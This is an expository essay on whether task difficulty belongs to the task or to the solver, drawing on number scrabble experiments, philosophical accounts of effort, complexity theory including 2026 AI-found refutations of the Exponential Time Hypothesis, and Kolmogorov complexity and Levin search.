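# Is task difficulty a property of the task or of the solver?

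## What it means to call a task difficult

People call exam questions, chess problems, jobs and tests for computer programs difficult, and in ordinary speech difficulty sounds like a property of the task, as weight is a property of a stone. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers still debate whether it is. The game of number scrabble is a useful first example. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 without repeating any, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces the game to Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who described it in 1969.

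Number scrabble is equivalent to noughts and crosses, since every move in one game has a counterpart in the other. The numbers 1 to 9 can be arranged in a magic square with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Exactly eight triples of different numbers from 1 to 9 sum to 15, and they are the eight lines of the grid. Picking 5 corresponds to taking the centre, picking an even number to taking a corner, and picking any other odd number to taking a side.

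People still find the number version harder. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, Zhang (1993) had 80 students each play one of four versions of the game against a computer that could not lose, aiming for ten draws in a row within 50 games. The version with lines was easiest, followed by the one with colours, and those with shapes and numbers tied for hardest. In the number game, students tended to open with a big number, which seems to get to 15 faster but doesn't help. A player looking at the grid can see that the centre lies on four lines, a corner on three and a side on two. To learn the same thing about 5, 4 and 3, the player has to put together the possible triples and add them up mentally, as Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998) point out in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*. In their experiment, with 90 students, the number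 version again took longest to learn, and more of the students who mastered it did so by repeating one fixed sequence of moves.

For the computer opponent there was no difference at all. Zhang ran all four versions with one program, because underneath they are one game.

Even if we count number scrabble and noughts and crosses as two tasks because the players see different things, number scrabble is harder only for solvers that find it easier to read lines off a drawing than to add. Simon called two representations informationally equivalent if an algorithm can translate each into the other, but allowed that they may still differ in which operations they make fast. Waszek argues that this approach compares representations only together with a particular way of using them.

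### Tasks, instances and solvers

A task is a family of questions with a criterion for success, such as multiplying two numbers. An instance is one question from the family, such as 37 times 48. A solver is anything that attempts a task, whether a person, an algorithm, a trained model, or a population of these.

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that leads from a question to an answer, like the long multiplication taught at school. The number of steps usually grows with the size of the input. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. To count steps in a way that doesn't depend on particular hardware, theorists use the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules.

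A trained model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and nobody writes out its steps. Training by gradient descent means repeatedly running the formula on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting every number slightly to reduce it. A language model is a model trained this way to predict the next piece of a text, and it can then answer questions or write programs.

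Each solver has a difficulty ordering, a ranking of tasks or instances from easiest to hardest. Difficulty is intrinsic if the task alone determines it, and solver-relative if it has a value only for a specified solver or class of solvers.

### Complexity, failure and unfamiliarity

Researchers in education and task design commonly distinguish a task's complexity, which depends on its parts and how they relate, from its difficulty, which arises when a person attempts it. Effenberger, Čechák and Pelánek summarize this view in *Measuring Difficulty of Introductory Programming Tasks* (2019) and measure both, mainly using 85 puzzles in which students steer a robot across a grid by stacking blocks of code. For complexity, they averaged three rankings: the number of programming concepts a puzzle needs, the number of loops and conditions, and the number of lines in the solution. For difficulty,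 they averaged four rankings drawn from the records of about 3,800 students: failure rate, median solving time, number of edits and number of test runs. The two results correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

That is good enough to be useful, and the exceptions are easy to understand. Students had little trouble with some puzzles that had elaborate solutions, because every concept in them had come up in earlier levels. A few others were hard even though they needed no advanced concepts, because the right sequence of moves was tricky to find. Effenberger and colleagues concede that trickiness could count as part of complexity, but they know no simple way to determine it from the task.

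The division between complexity and difficulty is less secure than it looks. Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák, in *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, offer it as a pragmatic division with limitations. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* goes further and defines complexity as dependent on the person too. On this account, the complexity a learner experiences is the number of interacting elements in the material, and what counts as one element depends on what the learner already has in long-term memory. The word "cat" is one element for a fluent reader and three for a child who is still learning letters. If that is right, nobody can count a task's elements without knowing who will do it.

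Difficulty is often estimated from success rates, a method with a large statistical theory behind it, but failure rate doesn't measure how long a task takes to solve. Across four kinds of programming exercise, Effenberger and colleagues found correlations between the failure rate and the median time of correct solutions ranging from 0.22 to 0.90. Failure rates also reflect many things unrelated to the puzzle. Many visitors try one task, look around and leave, and beginners often struggle with the interface rather than the problem.

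People also mistake unfamiliarity for difficulty. Number scrabble is less familiar than noughts and crosses, but Zhang's second experiment is evidence that this is not the main reason it is harder. With 60 students, Zhang changed only the computer's strategy, so that it now always opened with 5. The colour and shape versions, which were new to the students, became about as easy as the familiar grid, while the number version stayed the hardest. The change also broke the earlier tie between shapes and numbers, so the order of difficulty depended on how the opponent played, even though the students came from the same sort of group.

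### What philosophers say about effort

Philosophers became interested in difficulty through ethics, asking why a difficult feat is a greater achievement and whether difficulty excuses a person who fails to do what they ought. Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed account in *Achievement* (2015). She holds that an activity is difficult if and only if it requires intense effort, and that nothing is difficult without qualification. Climbing Everest seems simply difficult only because we assume the climber is human, and we can imagine an alien who would find it easy.

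The relativity of difficulty is widely accepted, but von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, disagrees with the appeal to effort. Carrying boxes down the stairs takes intense effort, but it is merely hard work. A mother who has promised a sick child two home runs in a softball game will try no harder than she would have anyway, yet the promise is difficult to keep. Violinists slightly less gifted than Jascha Heifetz do not necessarily put more effort into Paganini's caprices than he does; they are just more likely to slip. Von Kriegstein therefore keeps effort as one kind of difficulty and adds another, a low probability of success relative to a reference class such as adult human beings. This explains how Lionel Messi can do difficult things on a football pitch even when they are easy for him.

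*Difficulty*, a recent philosophical paper, also gives counterexamples to that view. A competent adult with pen and paper can reliably multiply 1237 by 1923, yet doing so is more difficult than multiplying 12 by 13. Rolling a six is unlikely, but it would be odd to call it difficult. The paper proposes that difficulty is the minimum share of a person's capacity for deliberate, step-by-step mental control that the task requires in the circumstances. This explains why practice makes tasks easier. A child counts 5 + 3 on its fingers, while an adult recalls the answer without counting.

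These accounts fit people better than they fit machines. A pocket calculator has no will or attention, so "effort" could only mean steps, time or energy. Probability of success carries over more easily, but a calculator given 37 times 48 either always gets it right or never does. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 appears only when one draws instances from a task, or solvers from a population, and it then depends heavily on which task or population one draws from.

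Difficulty can depend on the solver and still be a matter of fact, just as solubility depends on the solvent. Table salt dissolves readily in water and hardly at all in cooking oil, and "how soluble is salt?" has no answer until someone names the liquid and the temperature. The answer is then a number that any chemist can check. When people say "salt is soluble", they mean in water, much as they mean "for us" when they say that Everest is difficult. *Difficulty* likewise treats its subject as a relation that facts about the task, the person and the circumstances jointly determine.

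### Four positions

If relative properties can be objective, what remains in dispute is how much solvers have to agree. There are four positions.

- One ordering is valid for all solvers. If A is harder than B for any solver, then B is harder than A for none. This is intrinsic difficulty at full strength.
- One ordering is valid up to a bounded error. Every item *x* has a single value *D*(*x*), and each solver's own measure of difficulty stays within some constant *c* of it, where *c* may depend on the solver but never on *x*. Two solvers can then disagree about items of similar difficulty. They must agree on any pair whose values lie more than twice the larger of their two constants apart.
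- There is one ordering per class of solvers. Adults with pen and paper might share a ranking and calculators another, with no guarantee that the two resemble each other.
- There is an ordering for each solver only, and where two solvers agree, that is a fact about those two.

No single ordering of tasks by difficulty holds for every solver. Most people find it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two eight-digit numbers, but the reverse is true for a pocket calculator. Anyone defending a single ordering therefore has to restrict which solvers count, and the interesting question is whether a natural restriction exists.

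The bounded-error position is more resilient, as number scrabble shows. A player who writes down the magic square once can play every later game as noughts and crosses, so the fixed effort of translation becomes negligible over enough games. Not all differences between solvers may be of this kind, however. Zhang's students took longer to master the number game even though an easy translation existed, and a bound on the effort of translating does not cover the effort of finding the translation.

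### The lookup-table argument

Another problem for the idea of intrinsic difficulty is that any instance with a correct answer, however hard it seems, can be solved by a program that just prints that answer. Running this program takes no longer than writing the answer down. So if an instance's difficulty is the least computation any possible solver needs, every instance with a short answer is trivial.

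Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, gives the example of 6/3 and 1252/626. Most people would call the second division harder. But if a solver will only ever face one of these questions, the best policy in either case is to answer "2" without dividing.

The argument extends to any finite set of instances, since a solver can store all the answers in a table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of children learning multiplication tables by heart, and describes a hypothetical child who has memorised all products of two- and three-digit numbers and so never needs to multiply them. A table for ordered pairs of three-digit numbers would be large but not absurd, with 810,000 entries, while one for ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹. A table saves time but uses more storage, and somebody or something has to fill it in.

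By this argument, a single instance has no difficulty when considered alone and without reference to a solver. The argument mostly doesn't apply to whole tasks, because no finite table of answers covers multiplication in general. There are still two ways to assign a difficulty to a single instance, but each depends on something outside the instance.

One approach, which Hernández-Orallo takes, is to define the difficulty of an instance relative to its task. For each rate of error one might tolerate on the whole task, take the simplest program that stays within it, where a program's complexity combines its length and running time. Generous tolerances allow crude programs, while strict ones require more elaborate programs. The difficulty of an instance is the complexity of the simplest of these programs that gets it right. A program that always answers "2" is not among them, because it is no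 use for division in general. Awkwardly, an instance still counts as easy if a crude rule gets it right by luck.

The alternative is to count the stored answer as part of the program's length. Ko, Orponen, Schöning and Watanabe did this in the 1980s for tasks with yes-or-no answers. Their instance complexity is the length of the shortest program that decides the given instance correctly and is never wrong about any other, though it may decline to answer. *Certificate-Sensitive Subset Sum* (2025) gives a version with a limit on running time. A one-line table that answers this instance and declines all others always qualifies. The table has to contain a description of the instance, so the instance complexity is at most about the length of the shortest such description. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* informally calls an instance hard if no qualifying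 program is appreciably shorter than one that memorises it. This measure stops a lookup table from making every instance easy, but it still depends on a task, which determines what counts as a wrong answer elsewhere, and on a programming language in which to measure length.

### Four tests

We can ask four questions about any notion of difficulty. Does it apply to a single instance? Is it the same for all solvers? Can we compute it before anyone has solved the instance? Does it predict which solvers will fail?

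One measure of difficulty is the failure rate in a class of students. It can be applied to a single puzzle, but it varies from class to class and cannot be calculated until the class has attempted the puzzle. Effenberger and colleagues found that a stable ordering of puzzles by difficulty generally requires a few hundred attempts, and that failure rates stabilize more slowly than solving times. A failure rate is a good predictor of how the next class will do, provided that class resembles the last.

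Counting concepts and lines of code seems to work better before data are available, and Effenberger and colleagues recommend it as a stopgap for new puzzles. But they count the lines of the solution, so the measure is usable for a teacher who writes exercises and already has the solutions, but not for a problem that nobody has solved.

A single difficulty number that is the same for all solvers also seems unable to predict, by itself, who will fail. If two people try the same puzzle and only one solves it, the puzzle was equally difficult for both on this view, so something else must explain the different results. The prediction also needs a number for the solver and a rule for combining the two numbers.

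## Computational complexity as a solver-independent measure

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need, offers the strongest case that difficulty can belong to a task. Solvers differ in skill, so theorists measure a task by the time and memory the best possible algorithm would need, whether or not anyone has found it. Solvers also run on different hardware, but all reasonable computers can simulate one another without becoming impractically slow. If both points hold, whether a task is feasible for large inputs depends on the task, not on the skill of any particular person or machine.

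### P, NP and 3-SAT

An algorithm's worst-case time is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given length *n*. The class P contains every yes-or-no task that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case time is at most a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists treat P as a rough stand-in for "feasible" because powers grow much more slowly than exponentials. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

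The standard example of a task that seems to lie outside P is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For example, the formula (*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*) and (not *b* or not *c* or not *d*) is true when *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false, whatever *d* is. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. NP is the class of yes-or-no tasks for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal. *P vs. NP for Dummies* puts the problem informally as whether trying every possibility is ever essentially the best algorithm.

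Theorists rank tasks using reductions. A reduction from task A to task B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any fast algorithm for B yields a fast one for A. For example, deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match reduces to deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The formula has three variables for each country, one per colour, and a clause requiring at least one of them to be true. It also has a clause for each border and each colour that forbids both countries from having that colour. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and 410 clauses.

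In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every task in NP has a translation of this kind. The translation represents the whole run of the certificate-checking program as a grid, with one row per step, and describes each cell with variables. Clauses then require each row to follow from the one above, and the last row to contain a "yes". This makes 3-SAT NP-complete: it is in NP, and everything else in NP reduces to it. The resulting order of tasks doesn't refer to any solver. It also leaves out the difficulty of discovering a translation, which held up Zhang's students in number scrabble.

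### How much the machine matters

A Turing machine with one tape needs about *n*² steps to check whether a word reads the same backwards, because its head has to move back and forth between the two ends. With a second tape, it can copy the word and compare the copies in opposite directions, which takes only a few passes. Moving an algorithm from many tapes to one at most roughly squares the number of steps, and moving from an ordinary computer to a Turing machine also increases it at most polynomially. A polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so P contains the same tasks on all these machines. This is a version of the bounded-error position in which difficulty can vary between machines by a polynomial instead of a constant.

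Which problems count as feasible still depends on which machines count as "reasonable". A machine that could add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in one step would solve 3-SAT in polynomially many steps, by packing exponentially many cases into one enormous number. Theorists exclude it because no physical device handles unlimited digits at once. Quantum computers are harder to exclude. Peter Shor's algorithm of 1994 would let them factor whole numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer. If ordinary computers can't do it, whether factoring is feasible depends on which physically possible kind of machine is used. Theorists have a separate class for the problems quantum computers can solve in polynomial time, and that class is in effect defined by a kind of solver.

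Rankings finer than "polynomial or not" depend on the machine even more. Bill Gasarch discusses a recent case in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The schoolbook way to multiply two *n* by *n* grids of numbers takes *n*³ multiplications. In October 2026 OpenAI reduced this to roughly $n^{2.25}$. The following month it proved that an arithmetic circuit, which adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides whole entries, needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions, which settles the matter for such circuits. Nobody has proved the same for Boolean circuits, which work on the separate bits of each entry, so a faster method may exist there.

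### From growing inputs to single instances

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given chess position takes exponential time when the game is generalised to boards of every size. The proof rests on no unproved assumption, and the result holds for every possible algorithm. But ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so the lookup-table argument applies to it, and by this measure it takes constant time, as noughts and crosses does.

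The ranking can also mislead at the input sizes people encounter in practice. The exponential function $2^{n/1000}$ is smaller than the polynomial $n^{10}$ for every *n* from 2 to about 174,000. Worst-case time also depends only on the hardest instance of each length, so it doesn't determine how hard a typical random formula is, and a task can be NP-complete even if most of the instances people encounter are easy.

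Instance complexity, which counts a stored answer as part of the program's length, applies complexity theory to single instances. Orponen, Ko, Schöning and Watanabe added a time limit to it and proved that a task is in P exactly when, for some polynomial limit, the instance complexities of all its instances stay below one constant. If the task is in P, a single fast program solves every instance, so its length bounds all the complexities. Conversely, if such a constant exists, only finitely many programs are shorter than it, so one can run all those that never err side by side and wait for an answer. They also proved that if P and NP differ, an NP-complete task such as 3-SAT has infinitely many instances whose complexity exceeds any chosen multiple of the logarithm of their length.

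Instance complexity separates easy tasks from hard ones only over infinitely many instances. For any single formula, a designer can build a programming language in which the program for it is one symbol. Changing languages shifts all values by at most a constant, which doesn't affect the separation over an infinite family but can exceed the value of any particular member. Within P the measure is almost constant, so it can't explain why people find 1252/626 harder than 6/3.

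### Tasks with no best algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no best algorithm, so a task's difficulty can't always be measured by its best algorithm. His speedup theorem shows that for any rate of improvement, such as from 2ᵗ steps down to *t*, there is a yes-or-no task with the following property. For every program that solves the task, another program solves it faster by that much on all but finitely many inputs. This also applies to the faster program, so the sequence of improvements never ends.

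This result also relies on lookup tables. Blum's construction lists all programs and defines the task so that its answers differ, on some input, from those of every program that runs too quickly. Programs early in the list get far larger time budgets than later ones. A direct solver runs the listed programs up to their budgets, and the earliest ones take the most time. But each program has to be dealt with only once, so a solver that stores what happened with the first hundred can skip them on all later inputs. Storing the first thousand makes the solver faster again, and no finite table is the best because a larger one can always improve on it.

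Such a task has no optimal running time, even in principle. This weakens the case for intrinsic difficulty only to a limited extent. The task is still outside P, because if it had a polynomial-time algorithm, a few exponential speedups would reduce the running time to less than one step. The known examples of such drastic speedup are also artificial. For finding the certificates of NP tasks, Levin's universal search is within a constant factor of the fastest method, apart from the time needed to check answers.

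### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The complexity of most natural tasks is unknown. Proving 3-SAT infeasible would require showing that no possible algorithm solves it efficiently, and nobody has done this. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, observed that after more than 50 years the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, and thought it reasonable to conjecture that this reflects the problem's true complexity.

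Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had made that conjecture precise in 1999. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where *n* is now the number of variables. The strong version, SETH, concerns *k*-SAT, in which each clause has *k* terms. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in $2^{(1-ε)n}$ steps. Roughly, this means the possible advantage over brute force approaches zero as clauses get longer.

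Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released another. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) ten days earlier, with no human input. Both refutations come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. The running time is about $2^{n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The factor multiplying *n* tends to zero, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for every constant *c* > 0. This refutes ETH, and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH.

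*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where the saving comes from. The algorithm turns the counting problem into one huge sum over a network of nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It rewrites the tests that check whether shared strings match as a combination of terms that are each fast to compute, merges groups of nodes, and repeats. Each further level of recursion squares the number of nodes handled and lowers the exponent by a constant factor, so the saving keeps growing, but extremely slowly.

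Researchers had derived hundreds of other hardness results from the two hypotheses. Fortnow lists some of the results affected in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). ETH had implied that nobody can find *k* mutually linked points in a network much faster than by checking every group of *k*. SETH had implied that finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list takes about as long as comparing all pairs. Such claims have lost their support but may still be true, while others are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the new algorithms carry over to Independent Set, the task of finding a large group of points with no links between them. They do not evidently carry over to tasks whose solution has to be connected, because a natural encoding of connectedness uses about *n* log *n* variables, which is enough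 to eliminate the saving.

The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem either, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Their best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps, respectively. The new running time for 3-SAT is far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open.

Much of the old ranking survives in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a hypothesis Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. It rules out algorithms that take $2^{L^{1-ε}}$ steps on formulas of length *L*, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't lower the exponent by a fixed power of *L*, so they are consistent with it. For example, ETH implied that a restricted version of 3-SAT, whose formulas can be drawn without crossing lines, had no algorithm with an exponent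 growing more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of $n^{1/2-ε}$. Brunner and colleagues show that most reductions from 3-SAT carry over in the same way, so tasks mostly keep their relative order.

### Was 3-SAT ever that hard?

A realist about difficulty can accept all this. 3-SAT has the same complexity now as in 1999, and people were wrong about it, as they might be wrong about the height of a mountain. Even the theorems that assume ETH remain true, because they have the form "if ETH holds, then this task is hard".

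Relativists reply that nobody has ever had access to a solver-independent measure of difficulty. When people called 3-SAT exponentially hard, they were relying on its difficulty relative to known methods. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes from two years earlier on the reasons for believing in ETH, which come down to many failed attempts and personal opinion. Fortnow argued in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists lacked the tools for strong proofs of hardness, but that assumptions like SETH did "point to the extreme hardness" of certain problems because computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. That inference depends on what a particular population of solvers would probably fail to do, and ten years later that population included AI models.

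The practical evidence also supports the relativist, because the refutation doesn't make any formula that anyone will ever write down easier to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Majdoddin calculates that, for counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the bound Anthropic proved overtakes the best earlier algorithms only at about $2^{33858}$ clauses, and lowers this to about $2^{420}$ with improvements. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical SAT programs already use.

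The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is a claim about all algorithms, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would prove it false. If difficulty were only resistance to known methods, such an algorithm would add to the list of methods without refuting anything. The relativist is right that people can measure and use only difficulty relative to known methods, but it doesn't follow that difficulty is nothing more than that.

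The evidence for different hardness claims also varies in quality. Gasarch puts more weight on P ≠ NP than failed attempts alone would justify, because a polynomial algorithm for SAT would put every task in NP into P. No comparable theorem backed the belief that 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, needs about $n^2$ steps. That belief was disproved in the same month as ETH, by an algorithm from Anthropic that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. For a list of a million numbers, the algorithm saves about one per cent of the steps, ignoring hidden constants.

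### Finding and checking

The definition of NP rests on the idea that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An example came in July 2026 with the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near a point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point, and the conjecture was that it can then be undone as a whole.

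*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives a map in three variables, found with Anthropic's Fable model, that disproves the conjecture. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The map's third formula is $2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3$, which at (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, matching the third coordinate of the shared point. A patient student could check the remaining calculations in an afternoon.

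Finding the map was harder. A map of degree seven in three variables consists of three polynomials with 120 coefficients each, which gives only 360 coefficients to adjust, but the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them have to be zero. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

This gap is not evidence about P versus NP, because P versus NP concerns whole families of tasks, while refuting the conjecture is a single instance that a very short program can solve by printing the three formulas. Finding a counterexample also quickly became easier once one was known. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the refutation by the mathematician Levent Alpöge to 19 July. Gallagher had an infinite family of further examples the next day, and Speyer had a geometric explanation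 by 23 July. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) followed in September. The two-dimensional case is still open.

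## Description length and search effort

The formulas that refute the Jacobian conjecture fit on a single line, but nobody found them for 87 years. Complexity theory doesn't help much with such cases because it ranks families of inputs, not single instances. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, measures each string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself can print a record of a million coin flips. The answer to a problem can be written as a string, so description length is a candidate measure of difficulty for single instances.

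### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

To count program lengths, we have to fix a reference machine *U*, a computer or programming language that can run any algorithm. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is then

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change a string's complexity. Let *U* and *V* be two such machines. Since *U* can run any algorithm, it can run an interpreter for *V*, a program of some fixed length *a* that reads *V*'s programs and carries them out. Putting this interpreter in front of *V*'s shortest program for a string *x* gives a program for *x* on *U*, so $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + a$. An interpreter of length *b* in the other direction gives $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + b$. If *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*, the two complexities differ by at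 most *c* for every string.

The theorem proves the bounded-error position. It guarantees that two items keep the same order on both machines only if the gap between their complexities exceeds 2*c*, where *c* is the limit on how much an item's complexity can differ between the machines. Suppose two items have complexities of 30 and 40 bits on one machine, and 45 and 15 on another. The second item's complexity differs by 25 bits, so *c* is at least 25, and the theorem guarantees the order only for gaps of more than 50 bits. The gap on the first machine is 10 bits, and the order reverses on the second.

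In practice *c* can be far larger than that, because an interpreter for a real programming language may take many thousands of bits, while the patterns in a typical intelligence test take tens of bits. Hernández-Orallo (2014) therefore writes in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that the theorem gives some stability only for values that are not very small.

A designer can choose a machine that makes any one string simple, but simple strings are rare on every machine. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so on any machine fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. The set of simple strings is only roughly the same from one machine to another.

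Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be a description of the string much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for a string proves an upper bound on its complexity, but in general nobody can tell whether a shorter one exists.

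### Why a short description is not enough

Computing a string from a short description can take a very long time. One example is a table giving the outcome, under best play, of every legal chess position. The rules of chess and an instruction to try every continuation fit on a few pages, so by description length the table is about as simple as a few pages of coin-flip results, but no computer could finish calculating it.

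Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, introduced a measure of this in 1988. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most *s* bits longer than the shortest such program, where *s* is a chosen allowance. A string of a million zeros is shallow. So is a record of a million coin flips, because the shortest program that prints it does little more than copy it out. The chess table is presumably deep. A program that contains the finished table would run quickly, but it is far too long to fall within the allowance.

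Logical depth measures the work of running a good program, but a solver that faces a new problem has to find the program first.

### Levin's Kt and universal search

Levin combined the two costs in a single number:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)\},$$

where *p* ranges over the programs that print *x*, and τ(*p*) is the number of steps *p* takes. One extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. This exchange rate comes from his universal search, which finds a program without knowing anything about it in advance.

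In phase *i*, the search runs every program of length *L* up to *i* for $2^{i-L}$ steps, including the time to check the output. If no program passes the check, phase *i* + 1 begins, in which each program gets twice as many steps and the search adds programs one bit longer. Short programs get more time than long ones, but every program eventually gets as much time as it needs.

Suppose the best program for one item is 30 bits long and runs for $2^{10}$ steps. It scores 40, and the search finds it in phase 40, when 30-bit programs first get $2^{10}$ steps. Another item's best program is only 20 bits long but runs for $2^{25}$ steps, so it scores 45. This item is harder to find despite its shorter description, because the search has to reach phase 45.

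The score also bounds the total work, as Hernández-Orallo explains. No program is the beginning of another, so the quantities $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1. Phase *i* therefore takes at most $2^i$ steps, and all phases up to *k* together take fewer than $2^{k+1}$. This limit is about 2.2 trillion steps for the first item and 70 trillion for the second.

Universal search is slower than the fastest method by a constant factor of roughly 2 to the power of the program's length. This factor is about a billion for the 30-bit program and has more than 300 digits for a thousand-bit program. The search, which nobody uses to solve problems in practice, models a solver that knows only how to run and check programs.

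Kt is computable, which is a clear advantage over Kolmogorov complexity. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches a program that contains the string and copies it out. However, Kt has a weaker invariance theorem. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kt is stable between machines only if they can simulate each other in linear time. A machine that is ten times slower adds a little over three bits to every score. But moving from two tapes to one can square the number of steps, which doubles the second term in the formula. A 10-bit program that runs for $2^{25}$ steps scores 35, less than the 40 of the first item above. Squaring both running times changes the scores to 60 and 50, respectively, which reverses the order.

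### The difficulty of a task as search effort

Most tasks have no single string as their solution. Division needs a program that copes with many instances, and Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the steps needed to find such a program and verify it. A policy is any program that attempts the task. It is acceptable if its average score falls short of perfect by no more than a chosen tolerance. Where instances vary at random, one success proves little, so the search has to try a promising policy repeatedly. The difficulty of the task is the smallest value, over all acceptable policies, of

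$$L + \log_2 S + \log_2 B,$$

where *L* is the length of the policy, *S* is the number of steps it takes per trial and *B* is the number of trials needed to verify it. *B* is approximately $z^2\sigma^2/m^2$. Here σ² is the variance of the scores, *m* is the margin by which the average clears the bar, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

One of Hernández-Orallo's examples is a task that researchers have given to dolphins and sea lions: choosing whichever of two panels has fewer dots. A program can do this without counting by picking random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. Such a program was right 86.75% of the time with 100 points per panel, 84.95% with 50, 74.6% with 10 and 57.5% with 1.

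Many animal studies treat 80% as success. At that threshold, the formula gives about 97 trials to verify the 100-point policy and about 200 to verify the 50-point policy. Halving the number of points saves one bit of running time, but the smaller margin adds one bit of verification, so the totals for the two policies are almost equal. Lowering the threshold to 70% makes the task about three bits easier if these are the only policies available. The panels are the same at both thresholds, so this definition gives a task a difficulty only once someone has specified how well a solver must do.

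For sorting, Hernández-Orallo's measure is the effort of coming up with a sorting algorithm, whereas computational complexity is the number of steps the algorithm takes. The measure also differs from the complexity of the task's description, since an elaborate environment may have a very simple acceptable policy. The effort depends on what help the solver gets. If the task is to recite a long fixed text, and the correct text appears after each attempt, the policy that takes the least effort is to copy the text shown after the previous attempt. A solver that is told the policy avoids the search, so its effort is just the length of the message.

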